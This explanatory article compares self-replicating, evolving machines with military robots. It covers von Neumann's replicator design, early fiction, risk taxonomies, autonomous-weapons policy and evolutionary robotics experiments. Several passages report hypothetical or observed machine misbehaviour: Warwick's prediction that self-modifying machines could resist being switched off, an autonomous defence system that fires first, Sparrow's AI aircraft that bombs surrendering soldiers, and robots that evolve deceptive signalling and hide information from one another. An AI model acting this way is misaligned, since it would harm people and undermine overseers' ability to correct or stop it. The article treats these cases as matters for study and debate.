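# Self-replicating and evolving machines as a risk distinct from military robots

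## What are self-replicating and evolving machines?

A self-replicating machine is a machine or computer program that makes a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. An evolving machine is one whose design changes over generations by variation and selection, much as living species change, without an engineer designing each version. A machine can have one of these properties without the other. Writers on robotics and AI have long treated machines with both as a different danger from armed robots, because the machines' numbers and behaviour could change without anyone deciding that they should.

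The idea of self-replicating and evolving machines is older than the computer. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) searched mainly in English and found writers applying Darwin's theory to technology almost as soon as *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. Their book on the same history opens with a chapter, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, that distinguishes hardware from software. The distinction matters because programs that copy themselves and evolve already exist, while physical machines that manufacture their own kind are mostly still concepts and prototypes.

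### Controllers, replicators and Darwinian evolution

A robot's *controller* is the program that turns its sensor readings into actions. On a small wheeled robot, it might read distances from a ring of sensors and set the speed of each wheel. *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* (Nitschke and Eiben, 2023) calls controllers the brains of robots and notes that researchers have mostly evolved these brains, in simulation, without changing the bodies. Reports that robots evolved therefore usually describe changes in software.

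*Self-replication* always requires outside help. A computer virus, for example, needs a running computer. *Self-Reproducing Machines* says that no system is truly self-reproducing, since a copy always comes from a structure and a suitable environment together. As a working definition, it calls a machine self-reproducing if, within some range of environments, the machine collects and processes raw materials and manufactures a copy of itself. How much a machine achieves by replicating depends on what the environment supplies. A robot that snaps together two ready-made halves of another robot has replicated only in a weak sense. For physical machines, *closure* matters a great deal. It is the share of its own parts, materials and information that a machine can produce without outside supply. A *replicator* is anything that self-replicates, whether robot or program.

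*Darwinian evolution* is change in a population whose members reproduce, vary, pass on their variations and differ in how many offspring they leave. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, sketched this process for machines in a Cambridge talk around 1867. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, quotes the talk at length. Marshall imagined a machine that could make others like itself, whose descendants "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances, from the parent". Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. The argument also requires, though Marshall did not say so, that a machine that runs longer has more time to build offspring.

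The process stalls if any one condition is missing. If offspring do not inherit variations, a beneficial change disappears with the machine that had it. If every variant leaves the same number of offspring, the proportions of variants in the population do not change. Success in this process is usually called *fitness*, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In a population that reproduces by itself, fitness is the number of viable offspring, while in a program that breeds designs, it is a score calculated by a method that a person chose.

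Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that anything interesting will evolve. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli tested them on graph paper before getting time on a computer at Princeton in 1953. *From Idea to Reality*, also from Taylor and Dorin's book, describes his set-up as a strip of squares, some holding whole numbers. At each step, a number n put a copy of itself n squares away, to the left or right depending on its sign. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number took their place. These rules produced reproduction and heritable mutation. The population adapted, then stopped changing. Barricelli complained that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

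### How a machine can contain its own plan

Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long stretches of time, more complicated ones. A machine that does the same looks impossible, because it seems to need a complete plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the answer, framed the problem slightly differently in lectures at Illinois in December 1949, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and that an automaton that builds another must hold a full description of it as well as rules for building it. By that reasoning, each generation should be simpler than the last.

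He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, muscles, switches, and devices that weld or cut. Any machine X has a description, φ(X). A chain of rigid pieces can store this description in binary code, in effect as a punched tape. The replicator has three units.

- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
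- B, the copier, takes any tape and turns out two identical ones. It does not interpret what is on them.
- C, the control, runs B, then runs A on one of the two tapes, then ties the finished X to the remaining tape and cuts the pair loose.

So (A + B + C), given φ(X), produces X + φ(X). Since X can be any machine, let it be A + B + C. Then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

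and the machine has reproduced, tape included. Strictly, two tapes are one too few. A consumes one and the offspring carries off the other, which leaves the parent with none. The book's editor notes that if B makes three, the parent keeps a tape and can go again.

The regress never starts, because the tape describes only A, B and C, not itself. The offspring gets a copy of the tape. The same string of symbols is thus used twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) identifies this double use as the way around the paradox of self-reference. *From Idea to Reality* compares the machine to a Lego kit that can both follow and copy its instruction manual, which is itself made of Lego. Von Neumann argued that the design is not circular, even though C is part of the machine it helps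 to build, because he had defined all three units to work for any X before he chose which X to feed them.

The scheme also shows where inherited variation comes from. The machine can include a unit D that does some other job and is also described on the tape. A random change to the working parts of A, B or C will usually break the machine. A change on the tape is passed on to the offspring and to the copy of the tape it carries. A change to the description of A, B or C will probably make the offspring sterile, but if the change is to the description of D, the offspring reproduces normally and makes a modified D, as do its descendants. Biologists call the inherited description the *genotype* and the resulting body the *phenotype*. Nitschke and Eiben apply these terms to robots, where the genotype is a specification sheet in computer code.

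Von Neumann's result was about logic. He set aside fuel and energy, took the parts as given, and guessed that a machine would need millions of them before it could build anything as complicated as itself. A growing crystal reproduces itself by any naive definition, so to exclude crystals he proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo inheritable mutations. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, says he knew there were simpler ways to get replication alone, but wanted his design to meet the requirements for evolution.

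### Copying and inherited variation

Later writers have mostly found it more useful to distinguish copying from evolving. Taylor and Dorin call a machine that copies itself faithfully a standard-replicator and a self-copying machine that can evolve an evo-replicator. There are four possible cases, since a machine might copy itself, evolve, do both or do neither.

| | No inherited variation | Inherited variation |
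|---|---|---|
| **Does not copy itself** | A factory-built robot | Robot controllers that an outside program breeds |
| **Copies itself** | A program that copies itself exactly, such as a simple computer worm | Machines that reproduce with variation, such as von Neumann's automaton |

Robert Morris's worm of November 1988, which *More Recent Developments* lists among the first to spread over the Internet and do widespread damage, is an example of a program that copies itself exactly. Such a program can't evolve because its copies have no inherited differences for selection to accumulate. If ten thousand identical copies were running on ten thousand computers, some would spread faster than others, but only because they had landed on badly protected machines. Their descendants would be no better at spreading, because they would have the same code as all the others. The number of copies can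 explode while each one still behaves as its programmer wrote it, and if a nastier version appears next month, a person wrote that too. Exactness is a matter of degree, since copying processes make errors. For evolution to occur, a faulty copy must still work and pass the fault on.

Bred controllers, by contrast, evolve but do not copy themselves. The program that breeds them, called an *evolutionary algorithm*, repeatedly tests a population of controllers and makes randomly altered copies of those that score better. The copies inherit traits with some variation, and after many rounds the controllers may do things that nobody designed. But the outside program does all the copying. A controller that steers a robot round obstacles contains no instructions for making another controller, and such instructions would not help it, since its place in the next round depends on its test score. If the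 breeding program stops, the lineage ends. Engineers then typically load the best controller into as many robots of fixed form as they choose to build.

Only machines that both copy themselves and pass on variations can change in number and in behaviour without anyone running the process. Such machines exist in software. The best-known early case is Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which programs copy themselves imperfectly in a computer's memory. Nitschke and Eiben judged that, as of 2022, physical robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. According to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, people who design replicators for manufacturing usually regard evolution as a danger that their designs should prevent.

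The ordinary military robot, used for comparison from here on, is a factory-built robot. Engineers design its body and write or train its controller, and a factory builds as many as a government orders. Officers in a chain of command decide where it goes and what it may do. It can malfunction, an enemy can hack it, and a commander can use it for something terrible. But every unit exists because somebody ordered it, and it has the design that the engineers approved. A controller that keeps learning in the field complicates this slightly, because the robot's behaviour changes after delivery, but what one unit learns reaches the others only through a channel that people set up.

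### The early history of the worry

On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a pseudonymous letter by Samuel Butler, who had read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler argued that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. His machines are therefore closer to bred controllers than to wild replicators, with the whole of industrial society as the breeder. He was inconsistent about how long people would keep this role. He wrote that human help with the birth of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he suggested that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own, because people have an interest in giving them some. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that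 if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

It is unclear how seriously to take this. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that commentators disagree on whether Butler meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory, and in 1865 he published a piece treating machines as extensions of the human body. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) made the more durable argument that no single machine needs to copy itself if machines as a group produce one another, much as some plants cannot reproduce without bees.

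Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", has a group of that kind. In the English version of 1923, a factory makes artificial workers by the million from a secret formula, and governments buy them as soldiers. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, Alquist. As the end approaches, the managers argue about who is to blame, and their answers are close to the distinctions above. Dr. Gall first blames Europe for teaching robots to fight, then confesses that he secretly altered the design of a few hundred of them. Busman, who keeps the accounts, thinks a few hundred among millions don't matter. He blames the sheer number of robots and says that demand, not management, controlled it.

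In Čapek's play, the managers have only the formula left to bargain with. The robots cannot make more of themselves without it, but one of the humans has burnt both copies. A year later eight million robots have worn out, and a delegation tells Alquist, "Teach us to multiply or we perish." In von Neumann's terms, the robots have the constructor but have lost the tape. Nitschke and Eiben also observe that these robots contain no blueprint of themselves. *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the early literature, finds that Čapek was the only one of these writers to engage seriously with human control over robot reproduction. In the play that control works, in that it dooms the robots, but too late to save anyone. Čapek said in a London interview, quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, that "the product of the human brain has escaped the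 control of human hands".

Von Neumann, who supplied the theory, wanted automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get them. He said that above the critical size, the building of machines by machines could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. He seems to have meant this as good news rather than as a warning. After the 1949 lectures he worked on a version set on a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, but he had not finished it when he died in 1957. One machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the day could handle. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) describes the first working implementation, which was somewhat simplified.

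*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarises two 1950s stories about weapons that replicate themselves. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), killer robots built for a war between East and West become too dangerous for their designers to approach, keep reproducing on their own, and start to design their own offspring. In Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an inventor releases small self-copying metal crabs on a desert island so that competition for scrap will make them evolve into better weapons. The crabs evolve as he intended, and one of them kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

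## Why are they considered a different danger from military robots?

Arguments about armed robots are often about who should be held responsible when one kills the wrong people. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a pilotless aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and the AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A court would try a human pilot who did this for a war crime, but Sparrow found no suitable person to try when an AI did it.

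The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes picks the wrong targets. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow thought that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepted this for the weapons of 2007, but thought it would become unfair once a weapon really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would then influence its actions but not determine them. Holding the machine itself responsible only makes sense if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer, and Sparrow doubted that any machine ever would.

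He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not really control them but too immature to be fully responsible for what they do. He also held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. An army using these weapons therefore wrongs either the people they kill or the officer who takes the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, replied that a person of high enough standing could accept the blame in advance.

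Like ordinary military robots, Sparrow's aircraft exists because a government ordered it. Sparrow worried about the decisions the aircraft makes, while writers concerned about self-replicating and evolving machines also worry about how such machines come to exist.

### Engineering at one remove

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) used the term *second-order engineering* for building an evolutionary system that produces robots, rather than developing the robots directly as in ordinary engineering. The engineers still decide how the robots' inherited descriptions work and how those descriptions mutate and recombine, but they don't decide which robots the system produces.

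Eiben and colleagues gave two reasons to expect surprises. First, evolution produces many failures for each success, so a system that builds its variants in hardware will put many arbitrary robots into the world, some of them possibly harmful. Second, evolutionary novelties often arise when existing features take on new functions, and the direction and size of these changes are hard to predict.

The simplest danger on their list is *multiplication*. If robots reproduce fast enough, they can use up an area's space, energy or raw materials even though each robot is harmless. Eiben and colleagues compared this to locusts, which are harmless individually but can swarm, strip the crops from a vast area and leave people to starve.

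*Maladaptation* occurs when robots bred for a task evolve methods that harm people. This may happen because selection favours whatever helps with the task, regardless of side effects. The paper's examples are robots that dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In extreme cases, robots might injure people who get in their way. An engineer can give any machine a badly chosen goal, but in an evolving population nobody has to program the house-dismantling behaviour, and once it appears it spreads to later generations because it works.

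*Domination* is the possibility that robots become the leading "species" as a by-product of being better than people at something, such as intelligence, strength or emotional steadiness. They could be entirely benevolent. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a parent who understands a situation better than a small child does and therefore limits where the child may go. Nobody would be hurt, but people would lose some control over their own lives.

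They contrasted this with the worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which they said many people found implausible. An evolving robot has a body, so it could do serious physical damage with only the intelligence of an animal. Many weak robots might also cooperate, as ants and wasps do, on things that none could manage alone.

This argument is convincing for multiplication and maladaptation, since termites can ruin houses without knowing what a house is. It is much less convincing for domination, because a robot with the intelligence of a wasp could not control people's lives. The argument for that risk seems to depend on the general worry about very capable AI, which Eiben and colleagues had hoped not to rely on.

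The risks in the paper, such as robots consuming a landscape or a house, are also hypothetical. Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve more or less by themselves to arrive within a decade, and wanted people to discuss the dangers before then.

### Weapons that multiply

Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was then its chief scientist, had already compared replicating machines with weapons in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic "nanobots" can all copy themselves, which earlier technologies could not. He contrasted them with a bomb, which goes off only once, whereas "one bot can become many".

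Joy's other argument was that knowledge alone would be enough to build the new technologies, so a small group, or one person, could cause destruction on a scale that had once taken a state. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. The two arguments support each other, because a small group that couldn't build a million robots would only need to build one that could build the rest.

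Joy's division between old and new weapons is blurred because he put biological weapons among the old ones, and smallpox copies itself. Self-replication therefore separates germs and replicating machines from bombs and ordinary armed robots, rather than separating twenty-first-century weapons from twentieth-century ones. This somewhat weakens the claim that the danger is new. It also makes the danger easier to take seriously, since epidemics already show that something harmful can multiply without anyone setting its numbers, and can change its behaviour as it spreads.

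Joy was more alarmed by replication that does damage in the physical world than by software that copies itself. He had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, and regarded self-copying programs as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. That contrast is weaker now, because so much of the physical world depends on networks.

He was also too quick to assume that intelligent robots would soon replicate. He thought that they might be possible by 2030, and that a robot that makes evolved copies of itself would then be only "a small step" away. But an intelligent robot would still need a source of motors and batteries. Eiben and colleagues noted in 2021 that no 3D printer could make a complete working robot, and that the practical alternative was to combine printed body parts with ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors. A robot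 that needs a steady supply of processors has low closure.

### Where the two dangers meet

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, worried about both replicating machines and military ones. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported that he predicted that a computer would match some human thinking within 50 years, and that machines would afterwards be able to copy themselves as living organisms do.

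Two years later, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) described a defence system that responds to an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft, without human action. If the system were intelligent, Warwick wrote, it might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had a similar system. People could in principle switch it off, but whichever side did so would leave itself open to attack.

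Warwick's book *March of the Machines*, published that same week, took the argument further by predicting that arms races would keep pushing robotic weapons towards more autonomy. It also predicted that among machines able to modify themselves, any that drifted towards a will to survive would be more likely to resist being turned off. The two dangers would combine in an armed robot that developed such a will without any army intending it.

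Brookings' *Gaming the robot revolution* offers a good reply to this. Armies use robots so that machines are destroyed instead of soldiers, and a robot that tried to protect itself would defeat that purpose. The reply works as long as engineers decide what the robot is for, but it works less well if variation and selection also shape the robot, since machines that last longer may leave more copies whatever their makers wanted. So an arms race alone does not produce Warwick's self-preserving machine. That also requires something like evolution, which the factory-built military robots Sparrow described do not undergo.

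Warwick's point about the off switch is stronger, because it depends only on how people behave. In his example the switch works, but nobody dares to press it. Sparrow later made a similar case in more detail. Combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country has weapons that operate without supervision, the others have a strong incentive to follow. These pressures don't require replication, but they would apply just as much to a weapon that could replace its own losses. An army might well want such a weapon, and the inventor in *Crabs on the Island* had much the same idea.

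Professional AI researchers of the period were mostly unconvinced that machines would take over. In 2008 the president of their main American association, the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's chairs, recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but it also wanted more research on ways to verify what complex systems will do.

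The panel took smaller versions of both dangers more seriously. It recommended work on defences against future viruses and worms that could learn and reason, though Horvitz and Selman knew of no such malware. It also discussed who would be liable when autonomous systems cause unforeseen harm, and cited weapons targeting as an example of the high-stakes decisions such systems might make. According to *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either already existed or soon would. They also mentioned computer worms and viruses that resist extermination and had arguably reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

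The panel's scepticism probably doesn't count much against the fear of evolving robots. The panel doubted that machines would become intelligent enough to escape control, and it did not discuss robots that reproduce in its interim report. Eiben and colleagues were worried about robots with the intelligence of animals, and a cockroach that nobody can exterminate is a fairly good model for these.

The scepticism about intelligence did not last long either. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, but said that five years on a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He thought the field could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder.

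### Does the distinction hold up?

Put side by side, the claimed differences look like this.

| | Ordinary military robot | Self-replicating, evolving machine |
|---|---|---|
| **What sets their number** | Orders and budgets | Materials, energy and copying time |
| **Who chose the design** | Engineers, who approve each version | Nobody; it results from variation and selection |
| **Does behaviour change after release?** | Only through faults, learning or updates | Yes, over generations |
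| **Can people recall them?** | Usually, because the owner knows what it has | Only by finding every working copy |
| **Who answers for harm** | The maker, the commander or the state | Perhaps whoever started the process, many generations earlier |

Real weapons blur the distinction in every row of the table. The differences in number and recall still look like differences of kind, but the other three are matters of degree.

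Factories already make armed robots in bulk, so large numbers alone don't set self-replicating machines apart. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in April 2026 that robots had carried out 22,000 missions in the previous three months, and soldiers attacked by robots have little reason to care how the machines were made. But a factory stops when someone cancels the order, cuts off the supply of chips or bombs the building. Each self-replicating machine is also a factory, so the number of factories grows with the number of machines. This is true only of machines that can find or make their own parts. If robots assemble copies of themselves from motors and processors that people deliver, whoever controls the deliveries controls how many robots get made, as in an ordinary robot factory.

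*Recall* is difficult for some ordinary weapons too. Landmines can stay in the ground long after a war ends, and in a working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) listed "impossibility for termination" among the features of an unacceptable one. But replicators that survive an incomplete recall can multiply. If deminers clear 99 per cent of ten thousand mines, the hundred that remain are terrible for the people who live there, but their number will not grow. A hundred replicators left from ten thousand would need only seven doublings to make up the loss. This applies even to replicators that never evolve. A computer worm that makes exact copies of itself can come back from one infected machine that everybody missed.

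*Change after release* is a weaker dividing line than it first appears. Sparrow was already writing about weapons that learn from experience, and China's list includes "evolution", meaning learning through interaction with the environment. This is not Darwinian evolution, because a single device changes without having offspring. But the result may be similar for people near the weapon, because it no longer behaves as it did when somebody approved it. If the owner copies what one robot has learned to all the others, a whole fleet could change in an afternoon, much faster than robots could reproduce.

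Evolution differs from a weapon's learning in what determines the direction of change. Engineers choose what a learning weapon is rewarded for, even if they choose badly. In a population that reproduces by itself, the traits that accumulate are those that lead to more copies. This difference may matter a great deal, but learning weapons can also behave in ways nobody approved.

Existing proposals would not necessarily cover even weapons that learn. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that a weapon must meet all five of China's criteria before the ban applies. A weapon that learned in unpredictable ways would therefore fall outside the ban if its operators could still switch it off.

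*Choice of design* is also a matter of degree. Second-order engineering isn't limited to evolution, since engineers who train a neural network also set up a process that produces a controller nobody wrote line by line. People can also test a bred controller thoroughly before they install it in any robot. Whether someone examines each new version before it goes to work matters more than how the design was produced. Nobody would do this in a wild population of replicators, but somebody could in a laboratory, and there are many intermediate arrangements, such as checking a sample of the offspring.

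Both kinds of machine can leave a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Government experts at the UN wrote in their draft on autonomous weapons, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". That rules out the machine itself, one of Sparrow's candidates for responsibility, but doesn't settle which of the others should answer. Eiben and colleagues conceded that it is unclear how far the people who design an evolutionary system are responsible for its effects several generations later.

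The responsibility gap does arise differently in the two cases. Sparrow's weapon has to be very sophisticated before its officer is no longer responsible for what it does. An evolved robot can be as stupid as a beetle, because the gap comes from the number of generations between it and its makers. Even so, people who introduce a foreign species can deserve blame for the damage without having foreseen what each descendant would do, and the same reasoning would probably apply in many cases to whoever released the first robots.

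Armed robots are a different kind of danger from self-replicating machines and, on present evidence, a much more pressing one. They are built to do harm and are already doing it. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that a Kargu 2 drone had hunted down and attacked a human target in Libya the year before, which may have been the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. Governments have not agreed on binding rules even for these machines. In November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to American and Russian opposition. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

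A treaty of that kind might do little about replicators. The first item on China's list is lethality, meaning the device carries enough charge to kill. A mining robot that copied itself and took houses apart for their stone would carry no charge.

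## How are robot controllers evolved, and why are they hard to predict?

No robots reproduce in the wild yet, so most evidence on how evolved machines behave comes from laboratories, where researchers have bred robot controllers since the early 1990s. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that a machine able to learn would be too difficult for a person to design, but that mutation and selective reproduction might produce one.

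### One generation, step by step

The controller is usually a small artificial neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Sensor readings go in at one end and wheel speeds come out at the other. Each output unit multiplies every reading x by the strength, or *weight*, w of the connection it arrives through, and adds up the results. In many of these experiments the function tanh then squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, so that

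wheel speed = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where a negative speed means that the wheel turns backwards. If the wiring is fixed, the weights determine how the robot responds to any set of readings, so a list of the weights can serve as the genotype.

A simple example is a robot with two wheels and a sensor on each side. A sensor reads 1 when an obstacle is close on its side and 0 otherwise. This example omits the tanh to keep the arithmetic easy, so each wheel turns at a speed of 0.5 plus whatever the sensors add. The genotype is four numbers: what an obstacle on the left adds to the left wheel and to the right wheel, followed by what an obstacle on the right adds to each. The robot turns right if the left wheel is faster and left if the right wheel is faster.

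The breeding program starts with random numbers. Suppose it makes four controllers, runs each one on a robot for a minute, and scores each by how many metres the robot covers without hitting anything.

| Controller | Genotype | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | Turns away | Turns into it | 6 |
| B | −0.2, 0.1, −0.5, 0.4 | Turns into it | Turns away | 5 |
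| C | −0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | Turns into it | Turns into it | 1 |
| D | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1 | Turns into it | Turns away, too slowly | 2 |

When an obstacle is on the left, for instance, A's left wheel turns at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and its right wheel at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so A turns right, away from the obstacle.

The program keeps A and B and deletes the other two. It then recombines the survivors by cutting both lists in the middle and swapping the halves. One child gets 0.3, −0.4, −0.5, 0.4, and the other gets −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1. Finally, mutation changes a number at random, say the first child's −0.4 to −0.5. This child avoids obstacles on both sides and might cover 14 metres, while its sibling steers into them and might cover 1. With the parents still in the population, the average score has risen from 3.5 to 6.5, and the next round can begin. The program only compares scores, and nothing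 in it represents why the first child drives well.

Real experiments are much bigger, and their genes rarely have such separate effects. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues used networks with 30 connections and encoded each weight in 8 bits, for a genotype of 240 bits. They bred populations of 1,000 robots for 500 generations. In one version, the program kept the 200 best robots each generation, recombined a pair with a probability of 5 per cent, and mutated each bit with a probability of 1 per cent. Offspring therefore had an average of 2.4 mutated bits, and only about 9 per cent had none. A whole run tested at most half a million of roughly 10⁷² possible genotypes, and which ones it tested depended partly on chance.

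### What the robots evolved to do

The simplest experiment that Floreano and Keller reviewed used a round two-wheeled robot in a looping maze. It had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. In each of three populations of 80, most robots drove without collisions in under 100 generations. The fitness score did not define which way was forwards, but the best robots in every population drove with the six sensors in front, because robots that started out driving the other way hit more corners. They also settled at about half their top speed. When the researchers forced them to go faster, they often crashed because the sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds.

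In a second experiment, the same kind of robot had a simulated battery that lasted a third of each trial, and a black patch in one corner recharged it. The score rewarded turning the wheels fast and keeping away from the walls. It gave no points for reaching the patch, and a robot sitting there scored very little. After 200 generations, all run on real robots, the best ones explored the arena and returned to the patch with about 10 per cent of their charge left. Their networks had come to combine location with battery level, somewhat like the cells that encode place in a rat's brain.

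Both of these results make sense in hindsight, and the environment did not change while the robots evolved. Prediction gets harder when the environment consists of other evolving robots. Floreano and Keller also describe populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. The prey could drive twice as fast, but the predators had a camera and could see them from a metre away. Each robot faced the best opponents of the previous five generations. At first, prey evolved to race around and predators evolved to intercept them. Later prey waited and reversed away when a predator came close. Later still, prey went back to speeding along the walls, and predators responded by backing against a wall and waiting for them. No strategy was stable in ten simulated runs of 100 generations or in three runs of 25 generations on real robots. Thoroughly testing one generation's predators would have done little to predict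 how predators would behave twenty generations later.

Some outcomes are predictable, though, if the experimenter knows what selection rewards. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight robots the size of sugar cubes, which pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the points for an item or give them to the other seven. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule of 1964 predicts that such giving will spread when

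rb > c,

where c is the cost to the giver, b is the benefit to the others, and r is how closely they are related. If giving costs 1 point and brings the others 4, it should spread whenever r is above 0.25. Waibel and colleagues tried five values of r with five ratios of cost to benefit, and bred 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Altruism evolved whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever it was smaller.

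Evolved behaviour is partly predictable. Hamilton's rule predicts whether robots will help one another, but not how they will do it. The signalling experiments show how much this leaves unpredicted.

In these experiments, Floreano and colleagues put ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted round the food at once, so a robot that drew others there might lose its place.

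When each colony consisted of identical robots and the program selected whole colonies, the robots evolved to communicate, but in two incompatible ways. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up at the food and others approached. In the other eight, robots lit up at the poison, and in nearly all of those runs the others kept away. Signalling at the food worked better, scoring 260 on average against 197, but no run switched systems in its last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done worse. The robots, the arena and the scoring were the same in all 20 runs, so the difference in signalling came from the random genotypes and mutations.

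When the robots in a colony were unrelated and the program selected individuals, they evolved to light up far from the food. In 17 of 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light, and these colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. The likely explanation is that the first generations flashed at random but crowded round the food, so most of the blue light was there and approaching it helped robots find food. Once that response was common, a robot could draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling. The term describes the effect and doesn't imply that the robots' neural networks, which had ten inputs and three outputs, intended anything.

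Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process more closely in 100 groups of ten robots, again over 500 generations and 20 runs. The blue light revealed most about the food's position at generation 16. After that the robots evolved to light up less, particularly near the food, but never stopped completely. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up, and selection against doing so weakened. In the last ten generations 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe some robots in related experiments that lit up after reaching the food but drove behind it, where the others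 could not see them.

### From simulation to real robots

Most of this evolution took place in simulators, because testing real robots is slow. In the 2007 signalling experiments, each colony went through ten one-minute trials. With a single set of ten real robots, one generation of 100 colonies would have taken about 17 hours, one run of 500 generations nearly a year, and the 80 main runs about 76 years. Floreano and colleagues therefore evolved the controllers in simulation and then loaded some of them into real robots, where the controllers behaved as they had in simulation.

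Controllers evolved in simulation don't always work on real robots. A simulator omits some of the physics or models it inaccurately, and a controller may come to depend on these errors. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the *reality gap*. Floreano and Keller list several remedies. Researchers can test each controller in several environments, add random noise to the parts the simulator models badly, or occasionally correct the simulator using trials on real robots. They can also evolve controllers that keep adapting during a robot's life.

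Evolved designs can also depend on accidental details of physical hardware. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that an engineer reading the circuit diagram would have called irrelevant, because they were not connected to the main circuit.

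### Badly chosen scores

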